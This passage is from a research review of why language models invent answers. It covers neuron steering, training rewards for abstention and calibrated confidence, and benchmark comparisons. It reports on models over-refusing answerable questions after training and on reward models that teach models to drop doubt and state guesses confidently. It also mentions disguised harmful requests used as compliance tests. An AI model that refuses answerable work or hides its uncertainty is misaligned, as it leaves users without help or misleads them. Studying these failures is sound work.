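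To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0, which silences them, to 3. They measured how often the models then went along with four kinds of bad prompt:

- a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
- a passage containing false information, which the model had to use in its answer
- the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after a correct answer
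- a harmful request in wording designed to get past safety training

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average slope was about 3 percentage points per unit for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points between silencing the neurons and tripling their activity. The rise was not always steady, and in the smallest model the tendency to give in to a challenge increased and then declined.

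Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe. If so, a model invents an answer for the same reason it drops a correct one when challenged. This is the closest that researchers studying model internals have come to finding a character flaw, since one tendency would explain bad behaviour in four situations.

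But the tests don't all measure an excessive wish to please. A model that answers from a passage after being told to do so is following instructions, even if the passage is false. Impaired judgement could also produce much of the pattern. A model that has become worse at checking facts would accept more false premises and defend its right answers less well. It might also comply with more harmful requests, because recognising a disguised request takes judgement.

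The researchers could rule this out by showing that the models' ordinary abilities survive when the neurons are three times as active. They chose the neurons partly so that silencing them would do little harm to performance on TriviaQA, but that doesn't show that amplifying them is harmless. They themselves suggest that strong amplification may push a model's activity outside its normal range, and they concede that simply suppressing the neurons is not an effective way to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

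The researchers' evidence that the H-neurons predate post-training is stronger, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Without retraining the classifiers from the post-trained models, they applied them to the matching base models. The classifiers still predicted errors better than chance in all six models and on all three question sets. Post-training had also changed the H-neurons' weights less than the average neuron's. A signal that predicts errors is therefore already present in base models, but this doesn't show that it encodes over-compliance there, because the researchers ran the four compliance tests only on the post-trained models.

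The neurons may not be the same for every kind of mistake, either. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers on six kinds of task in five small models. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the task they were trained on and 0.56 on the others, which is close to chance. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature. However, their tasks included judging the tone of financial news, making moral judgements and finding security flaws in code, and few people would call a wrong answer on these a hallucination. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a general "error" signal than against a shared signal for invented facts.

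### A re-examination with much smaller effects

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two closely related models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The neurons it found again predicted hallucinations. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on Natural Questions. A classifier trained on TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.72. The signal therefore seems to carry over between sets of factual questions, even if not to moral judgements or computer code.

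The H-neurons are probably a sample from a larger group of neurons that carry the signal. Of the 22 neurons that the method selected in Gemma across the three question sets, 19 had activity that closely tracked that of at least one unselected neuron. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty in the classifier makes it keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily, so resampling the training data produced noticeably different selections. No neuron was selected for all three question sets.

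Changing the H-neurons' activity had small effects. Silencing them in Gemma lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas a fix for hallucination should leave accuracy about the same or raise it. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop was specific to the H-neurons. Doubling the H-neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

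Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. But their significance test compares the silenced model with the unmodified one, not with the random control. In MedGemma, changing random neurons moved accuracy on biomedical questions by 1.8 points, more than silencing the H-neurons did, so an effect of one point is weak evidence.

These results don't refute the over-compliance reading, because the researchers did not repeat any of the four compliance tests and scored explicit refusals as incorrect. If silencing the neurons had made Gemma decline some questions instead of guessing, its accuracy would have fallen slightly and it would have given fewer false answers, as Gao and colleagues would predict. If silencing them had damaged Gemma's memory, accuracy would also have fallen, but Gemma would have given more false answers.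 Counting right, wrong and declined answers separately would distinguish these possibilities.

### What a lever on behaviour proves

Steering experiments test whether a large artificial change in a signal can make a model invent answers. Even if it can, the model's everyday inventions may have another cause, just as a talkative person may be sober even though alcohol makes people talkative. Che and Li's results for Gemma show that this is a practical concern.

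The effect also depends on where researchers apply the change. When Simhi and colleagues steered small models towards right answers, changing the main stream of activity between layers lowered accuracy so much that it cancelled the benefit. When they instead changed the attention heads, which move information between words, at most 7% of the answers that had been right became wrong. A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks usable information, because the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place.

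An internal signal that changes a model's answers when researchers manipulate it shows a disposition to make things up only if it meets three further conditions: it influences answers at the strengths it normally reaches, it does so in several different situations, and it does not simply make the model less able to recall or check facts. The H-neuron experiments cover several situations but don't settle whether the other two conditions hold. The Llama direction meets the condition about normal strengths, but only for questions about names.

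An experiment on Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, led to a bolder conclusion on much thinner evidence. The experimenter compared prompts in which the user sounded confident with ones in which the user sounded unsure. The model matched the user's tone 97.5% of the time for confident prompts but only 57.5% of the time for unsure ones, and otherwise replied confidently. When the experimenter copied internal activity from one kind of prompt to the other, the same layers could restore either tone. The experimenter inferred that the two tones compete inside the model, with a bias towards confidence, and called hallucination a "policy failure".

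However, the experiment measured whether the model copied the user's tone, not whether its statements were true or whether it knew the answers. A confident reply to an unsure user could therefore have been correct. Many of the same layers also controlled how formal the reply was, so the experiment may have located where this model sets its style, which would not explain why it invents facts.

Of the three faults, poor self-knowledge and a low threshold both have some support from inside the models, though mostly from small ones. Claude's answer about Karpathy points to the former and Gemma's answers about invented places to the latter. (The claim that features linked to deception become active during hallucination is a separate matter, which bears on whether the model is lying.)

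Some researchers have had more success with signals that combine many features or neurons. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, extracted directions associated with inventing facts about unknown entities and found that steering along them changed this behaviour with little disruption to the model. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* trains the effect of steering into the model's weights, so that the model answers questions it knows the answers to and abstains on others, without any intervention while it runs. This shows that a model can learn to act on a signal of what it knows, but the training may also have made the signal clearer, so we can't tell how well the original model could have used it.

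## Training that raises or lowers guessing

If two copies of a model know the same facts but decline different numbers of questions, something other than knowledge must explain the difference. Researchers can make such copies by training one model in two ways, and can check that the copies know the same facts by telling both to answer every question. Several experiments close to this design show that training can raise or lower how often a model guesses, though it often also changes what the model knows or how well it judges its own answers.

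### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Researchers had long suspected that developers were accidentally teaching models to make things up. A model whose post-training includes sample answers with facts it never learned might pick up a general habit of stating things without grounds. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They asked it each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested the copies on other questions.

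The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they did learn them, their accuracy on the test questions fell in a nearly straight line:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Accuracy is in percent, and K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. One copy of the model, trained only on unknown facts, still answered 96% of test questions about the best-known facts correctly at its best point, but only 56% after fifty passes through the data. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

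The model lost facts it had learned. If it had only picked up a habit of guessing, it should still have answered questions about those facts correctly, so these results support the suspicion less than they seem to.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) followed this up with small Qwen and Llama models. Training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other well-known facts by about 15 points, while training on known facts alone lowered it by almost nothing. To find the cause, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were losing accuracy because it had picked up a habit of asserting baseless things, both kinds of name should have done the same damage. With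 a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for realistic names, with partly scrambled names in between.

Their explanation is that similar names have similar internal representations, so storing "Bergadena is in Greece" also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece. Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy's outputs cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

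The effect that Gekhman and colleagues found is mostly damage to knowledge, which is a competence failure. The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues doesn't rule out a habit of guessing as well, because it tested only facts that the model had known well, and a greater willingness to guess would show up on the questions it couldn't answer.

### What a model learns to say about unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can learn what replies to such questions usually look like. It should therefore fall back on that kind of reply whenever a question is unfamiliar.

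In one experiment, researchers trained three copies of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA questions. The first copy's training data had the correct answer to every question. The second's had "I don't know" in place of the answer to each unfamiliar question. The third's had the same number of "I don't know" replies, but on randomly chosen questions. As new questions became less familiar, the first copy gave more wrong answers, while the second declined to answer more often. The third declined about as often whether or not a question was familiar, much like the hypothetical Model C.

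Rewards also changed how often the model guessed. The researchers gave two points for a right answer and deducted three for a wrong one. When they also deducted three points for declining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. With no penalty for declining, answering was worthwhile only above 60% confidence, and the model increasingly declined unfamiliar questions.

This is good evidence that guessing is partly a disposition. All the copies started with the same knowledge, and the researchers changed only the replies or rewards attached to the training questions. The test questions were new, so the copy that declined selectively must have used some internal sign of familiarity. It may already have had a usable sign, or training on which questions got "I don't know" replies may have helped it develop one.

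### Training with a right-or-wrong reward

Developers now train reasoning models largely by rewarding answers that a program can check. The usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, as on most tests. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, and instructed them in each problem to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

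After training, the models were much less likely to decline problems that had no answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% after. The other three models declined 1% or less after training. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the Qwen model declined 85%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 85%, compared with 90% under the ordinary reward.

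As with the redacted documents, the information here is missing from the text rather than from the model's memory. Shi and colleagues also tested factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located, and the Qwen model declined 99% of them. But every answerable question in their tests was mathematical, so the model might have learned either to spot unanswerable questions of any kind or to decline almost anything that wasn't maths.

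### Scoring declined answers separately

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training a model on factual questions. One gave the model one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer and minus one for a wrong answer. A right-or-wrong version also gave minus one for declining. Two other versions used sample answers instead of rewards. In the first, the sample was always the correct answer. The second used "I don't know" for any question the model had failed in all 256 attempts.

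They trained the models on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the average percentages of right, wrong and declined answers when the models had no documents to consult.

| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 / 53 / 15 | 23 / 61 / 16 |
| Correct answers only | 25 / 75 / 0 | 21 / 79 / 0 |
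| Correct answers and "I don't know" | 20 / 34 / 47 | 10 / 11 / 79 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37 / 63 / 0 | 29 / 71 / 1 |
| Separate score for declining | 31 / 21 / 49 | 19 / 13 / 69 |

The two versions of Llama had the same training except for the reward for declining to answer. The version with a separate score for declining gave well under half as many wrong answers as before training and lost only one point of accuracy. The version with the right-or-wrong reward became more accurate but stopped declining, so it also gave more wrong answers than before training.

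The difference comes from how the training method compares replies. The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the replies that score above the group's average. Suppose it gives one false answer and one "I don't know". Under the right-or-wrong reward, both score −1 and training reinforces neither. With the separate score, the "I don't know" gets 0 and the average is −0.5, so training reinforces the "I don't know". In a larger group, declining scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the threshold for answering is 50% accuracy.

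Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for declining, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. They ran this comparison with Llama on CRAG, this time giving the model documents to consult.

| Reward for declining | Threshold it implies | Right | Wrong | Declined |
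|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

This is the most direct evidence that training can set the answering threshold, since changing one number in the reward more than doubled how often the model declined. The model also declined roughly the right additional questions. Raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 3.6, so it would otherwise have answered about 63% of the newly declined questions correctly. That is what we would expect if it had stopped answering when it was between 50% and 75% sure. Wei and colleagues call this version's abstention excessive, but that depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each error lost three points, this version would be the only one of the three to score above zero.

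### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and reward it for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its true chance of being right.

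In one of their examples, the question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The winner was Annick Bricaud. A model trained with the ordinary reward answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model answered David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence. If each guess had a 25% chance of being right, the ordinary reward would average 0.25 for either model. Under RLCR, an answer given with 25% confidence scores 0.4375 when right and −0.0625 when wrong, for an average of 0.0625. An answer given with 100% confidence scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of −0.5.

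A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it can score a deliberately wrong answer above an honest one. At 25% confidence, the honest answer would average about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn zero. In a toy guessing game, a model trained with this penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, though the same penalty caused no such collapse on realistic questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a family of rewards that also peak at honest confidence but penalise overstating it less than understating it.

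HotpotQA supplies paragraphs to reason from. Damani and colleagues removed some of the paragraphs the model needed, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of the dataset's questions. They tested the model on the original HotpotQA and six other datasets, including TriviaQA, where it had to rely on memory.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: AUROC |
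|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 58% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 61% | 0.06 | 0.73 |

The two trained models are about equally accurate, but only the RLCR model's stated confidence helps predict which answers are right. Asking the other model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

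Unlike the separate score for declining, this reward sets no confidence threshold for answering, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns slightly more than zero on average. It trains the model to report its uncertainty and leaves the user to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

Later work has tried to fix two weaknesses of the approach. Training can reinforce only the confidence levels a model produces, so if a model nearly always states 95%, training will rarely reinforce 30%, even where 30% would get a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a round of training on sample answers that cover the whole range of confidence. This improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers with five different confidence rewards, without lowering accuracy. A model may also state different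 confidence levels for answers that mean the same thing. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) therefore drops stated confidence and rewards a model when its right answers agree with one another and its wrong ones disagree, which should make errors easier to detect by asking the same question again.

### Reward models and confident wording

All of these rewards depend on checking whether an answer is right. For open-ended replies, developers often use a reward model trained on human preferences, and several studies have found that reward models favour confident answers regardless of whether they are right.

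*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the scores a reward model gave to different wordings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The bias seems to come from the human raters, who marked down hedges but did not particularly favor emphatic wording. Models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and those trained only to follow instructions did the opposite.

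*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to the same reply. The reward models it tested consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the higher confidence score, even for replies that human raters had rejected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still lists overconfidence among the biases of the best reward models.

Training a model to avoid hedging can change how it words its answers without making it answer more questions. The model might say "It was 1998" instead of "I think it was 1998, but I'm not sure", which turns an honest guess into a hallucination if the date is wrong. Leaving out the doubt would be a trained disposition, separate from the model's threshold for answering.

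Reward models can also lack the knowledge to check a reply. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model gives unfamiliar material whatever score such material received in its own training. If that score was high, the reward model will reward invented details. They built reward models that score unfamiliar claims low, and language models trained with these wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries.

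### Did the threshold move, or did self-knowledge improve?

A model that gives fewer wrong answers after training may have a higher threshold for answering, better self-knowledge, or both. To tell which, researchers need to measure its self-knowledge and its accuracy when it answers every question.

Wei and colleagues don't report the untrained model's accuracy when forced to answer everything, and a difference of about four percentage points in that figure would change the conclusion about what training did. The Llama version with the right-or-wrong reward answered every question and got 36.7% right, which is a reasonable estimate of what the version with the separate score could have done. If so, the latter's sensitivity, in the signal-detection sense used earlier, is about 1.5. If the untrained model would also have got 36.7% right, its sensitivity was only about 0.2, and training greatly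 improved its choice of questions to decline. At 32.5%, its sensitivity would already have been about 1.5, and training would have changed only the threshold.

Damani and colleagues ran this kind of test as a comparison for RLCR. They trained a model with a reward of half a point for declining to answer, then told it never to decline and asked for its confidence. On HotpotQA it got 62.1% right, against 63.0% for the model trained with the ordinary reward, so the two were about equally able to answer. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61, against 0.50 for the ordinary-reward model. Rewarding abstention therefore improved the self-knowledge the model could express, though less than RLCR did.

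The improvement may come partly from the model reporting what it could already have worked out. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's probabilities for the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, even though it stated near-certainty about almost everything. On TriviaQA, the same probabilities were no better than chance, and a separate classifier trained to predict the model's errors reached only 0.57, while RLCR reached 0.73. RLCR seems to have added something there, unless the classifier did poorly only because it was trained on HotpotQA questions and failed to generalize.

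*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measures accuracy separately from how well a model judges its own answers (AUROC), across 36 combinations of model, task and method. Training for accuracy alone consistently raised the share of right answers, but AUROC rose in some cases and fell in others. The overall trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors still improved in 28 of the 36 combinations. A model that knows more can therefore make fewer errors at the same rate of declining, even if it gets worse at judging its own answers.

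Training a model to use a fixed threshold also seems easier than teaching it to follow whatever threshold the user states. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes two 2025 experiments that tried the latter. In one, the model was trained with the threshold written into the question, but its decisions did not change with the threshold. In the other, a single model trained on several penalties responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external filter when the penalty was high.

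### Over-refusal and new subjects

In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, training Qwen on sample answers that included "I don't know" cut its wrong answers to 11%, slightly fewer than with the separate score for declining. But it got only 10% of the questions right, about half as many as with the separate score. Before training, Llama solved 83% of the GSM8K problems. After training on factual questions with "I don't know" among the sample answers, it declined 91% and solved 2%. With the separate score, it solved 85% and declined 3%.

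Rewards can cause over-refusal too. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model declined about 96% of the CRAG questions and got essentially none right. If a grader marks too many good answers as wrong, declining earns more reward on average than answering. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when all of a model's attempts at many questions are either wrong answers or refusals. Training then favours declining before the model has learned which questions it can answer. The paper's method avoided the trap and reduced wrong answers on Natural Questions while raising accuracy by about 4% for Llama 3.1 and 3% for Qwen2.5.

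Gains in calibration don't always carry over to new subjects. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, the model's average calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the six other question sets, compared with 0.46 on those six after training with the ordinary reward. After RLCR training on maths, the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.52. It had evidently learned to judge its maths better than its memory for obscure facts.

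Larger models may lose less accuracy when trained to decline questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for declining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. In the largest model that Wei and colleagues trained, Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from 29% to 21% while accuracy stayed at about 51%. The 8-billion-parameter model improved more, but it had guessed wrongly much more often to begin with.

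The change may not be permanent. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that further training for other purposes can weaken a model's ability to abstain, so adapting a cautious model to a new task may make it guess again.

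## Comparing released models

Comparing released models is rougher than running a training experiment, because released models differ in many ways at once. But it can still test the simplest form of the competence view, which is that models make things up only because they lack knowledge. If that were true, models with similar accuracy should make similar numbers of errors, and a much more accurate model should make far fewer.

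AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of specialist questions, is useful here because it counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. A program built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer each question once, in their own words and without tools, and another language model marks the answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. For version 1.1, from October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark from 6,000 questions to 3,000 by removing questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. Scores on the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

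### Similar accuracy, different numbers of errors

Any two of accuracy, net score and non-abstention rate determine the third. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 with an accuracy of 65% and a net score of 43. It therefore answered 22 of every 100 questions wrongly, which is 63% of the 35 it did not get right. The same arithmetic gives the missing figures for Claude Opus 5 and for the two models from Artificial Analysis' version 1.1 page, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. For Gemini 3 Flash, the table combines the accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed in March 2026 with the rate in TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. The other figures come from Jackson and colleagues. The published numbers are rounded, so the calculated ones could be off by a few points. The last column leaves out partial answers.

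| Model | Version | Accuracy | Non-abstention rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 54% | 91% | 42 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61% | 62% | 24 | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 63% | 22 | 25% |
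| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 69% | 22 | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 11% | 5 | 7% |

Neither prediction holds. Grok 4 and GPT-5 are equally accurate, but GPT-5 gives ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Fable 5 is four times as accurate as Claude 4.5 Haiku but gives the same number of wrong answers.

But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal knowledge. Grok 4 left about 22% of questions without a full answer and GPT-5 about 12%, so Grok 4 might have scored higher if both had been forced to answer everything, which the AA-Omniscience leaderboard doesn't require. Kalai and colleagues' comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA is better evidence because it also tested the models when they were told to guess. Their accuracy was then about equal, although o4-mini had answered 97% of the questions and GPT-5-mini 25% when they were free to abstain.

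The same problem affects the comparison between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions in a hundred right, but Carbon leaves about 37 without a full answer, compared with Fable's 10. If Carbon could answer a quarter of those 37 correctly, the two would have the same accuracy. That is possible, since Claude Opus 4.5 got about 27% right on the SimpleQA questions it had first declined. We therefore can't tell whether Fable 5.1 knows more or is just more willing to answer. For a user, the choice depends on how harmful an error would be. Fable's 9 extra right answers come with 17 extra wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one.

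Carbon's figures do show that it has good self-knowledge. About 93% of the answers it gives are right. If it declined questions at random, like the hypothetical Model C, its accuracy would stay at about 93% when it answered every question, but the highest accuracy on the leaderboard is 68%. If Carbon also got 68% right when answering everything, its sensitivity, in the signal-detection sense, would be about 2.2, close to that of the hypothetical Model B.

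### A year of changing places

Artificial Analysis (2025) reports that when it launched the benchmark in November 2025, Anthropic's models did well because of their low non-abstention rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well because of their accuracy. Google then took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the model's net score of 13 mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's. Gemini 3 Pro's non-abstention rate was 88%.

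A year later, Anthropic has the most accurate model and Google has two of the lowest rates. Carbon's rate is 11%, and its accuracy is about 59% on the harder version, not far above the 54% Gemini 3 Pro achieved on the original. That gain in knowledge is too small to explain such a large fall in the rate. Google must have changed how readily its models answer, how well they judge their own answers, or perhaps both. The tendency to guess is therefore not a fixed trait of a company's models.

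A model can also get a low rate without knowing much, by declining nearly every question it can't answer. Declining questions it can answer doesn't raise the rate. In August the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model so small that it could hardly know many of the answers. Gemini 4 Argon, whose 4% is the lowest rate in version 1.1, loses some correct answers by declining. Its net score is no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right.

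### Percentages of different things

News coverage often treats the non-abstention rate as a share of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% non-abstention rate. Under that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions. It actually answered about 41% of them incorrectly.

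Voss (2026) makes the same mistake in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* and probably also names the wrong model, since Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11% and Argon at 4%.

Dividing the rate by accuracy to get the number of wrong answers per right answer is also a mistake, because the two percentages have different denominators. For Gemini 3 Pro, the division gives 1.6, which would mean more wrong answers than right ones. The true ratio is 41 wrong answers to 54 right ones, or about three to four.

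### Long conversations, with and without web search

Most people don't use chatbots to answer isolated trivia questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in longer conversations on four subjects: legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and computer code. Each of the 950 conversations begins with a prepared question. A second language model then plays the user and writes follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

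Outside the coding questions, a judging program splits the replies into separate claims, searches for each cited source and reads the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a reply cited the real SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although its questions were chosen so that their answers should not change. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed this error. On about 120 claims that two people had also labelled, the program's labels matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the source was real and 88% on whether it supported the claim.

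Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result, hallucinating about 30% of its claims, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5.2 with search and extended reasoning also hallucinated around 30%. Newer models may do better.

Web search supplies missing facts, so the share of errors it removes gives a rough idea of how much of the problem is missing knowledge. On short questions, search removes nearly all the errors. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are wrong. In long conversations, search only halved the error rate. In many of the remaining errors, as in the SimpleQA example, the model had a suitable source but invented a detail.

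Those errors could still come from a lack of competence. A model may find the wrong passage or misread the right one. It may also write a detail it has no support for, because the instruction asks for cited claims and a fuller reply looks better. Naboulsi found that asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models, so the benchmark's instruction may increase the error rates that the benchmark measures. Fan and colleagues also found that hallucinations became more common later in a conversation, as replies built on earlier mistakes. Turning on reasoning reduced hallucinations, but adding more reasoning did not always reduce them further.

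### Is the tendency the same on every test?

If a model has a stable disposition to guess, it should guess more than other models on most tests. Comparing rankings is a poor way to check this, because the tests' rates have different denominators. HalluHard's rate is a share of the claims a model makes, so the nearest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the share of attempted answers that are wrong (last column of the table). By that measure Claude 4.5 Haiku (58%) does about as badly as GPT-5 (56%), although its non-abstention rate is 26% and GPT-5's is 81%. Haiku declines most of the questions it can't answer, but it knows so little that over half of the answers it gives are wrong. A model could therefore rank near the top of one leaderboard and near the bottom of another while behaving the same way on both.

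The comparison is fairer if we count the same thing on both tests, and Haiku then looks reasonably consistent. It declined readily on AA-Omniscience, and it abstained or hedged on Şenol and colleagues' unanswerable questions more often than any of the other 13 models. But both tests use short questions, and Nova Pro's uneven results showed that even then, a model that holds back on one kind of question may not do so on another.

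*HalluWorld* (2026) found large differences even between similar tasks. It checks a model's statements against a small, fully specified artificial world, so the model needs no outside knowledge. On the 12 hardest combinations of task and text format, the seven best models had average hallucination rates between 15.5% and 20.0%, but each model's rate varied much more from one combination to another. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning made no errors on one combination and had a 46% rate on another. GPT-5.5 with reasoning ranged from 0% to 37.5%. OpenAI's older o3-mini, at 17.0%, did as well on average as GPT-5.5.

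These are the hardest cases, which exaggerates the variation. Errors about a fully described world are also more likely to be failures of reading or reasoning than guesses about unknown facts. Still, the type of task evidently matters a great deal, and a single rate for a model hides this. Claims about a model's character need several kinds of test, all using the same measure.

### Answers that change from one day to the next

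A model can also answer the same question differently at different times. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and closely examined the replies to 22 of the questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, but they sometimes presented outdated rules as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

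A chatbot that can search the web may change its answer because it found a new page, so the change doesn't show that the model had the right fact all along. In a separate trial of claims circulating online, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months. In one case, several chatbots wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight as real. Some corrected themselves days later, often using new information from Full Fact's own articles, which they cited. Answers can also change because a company updated a model without changing its name. To rule out both causes, researchers need to repeat a question many times on one fixed version of a model with search turned off.

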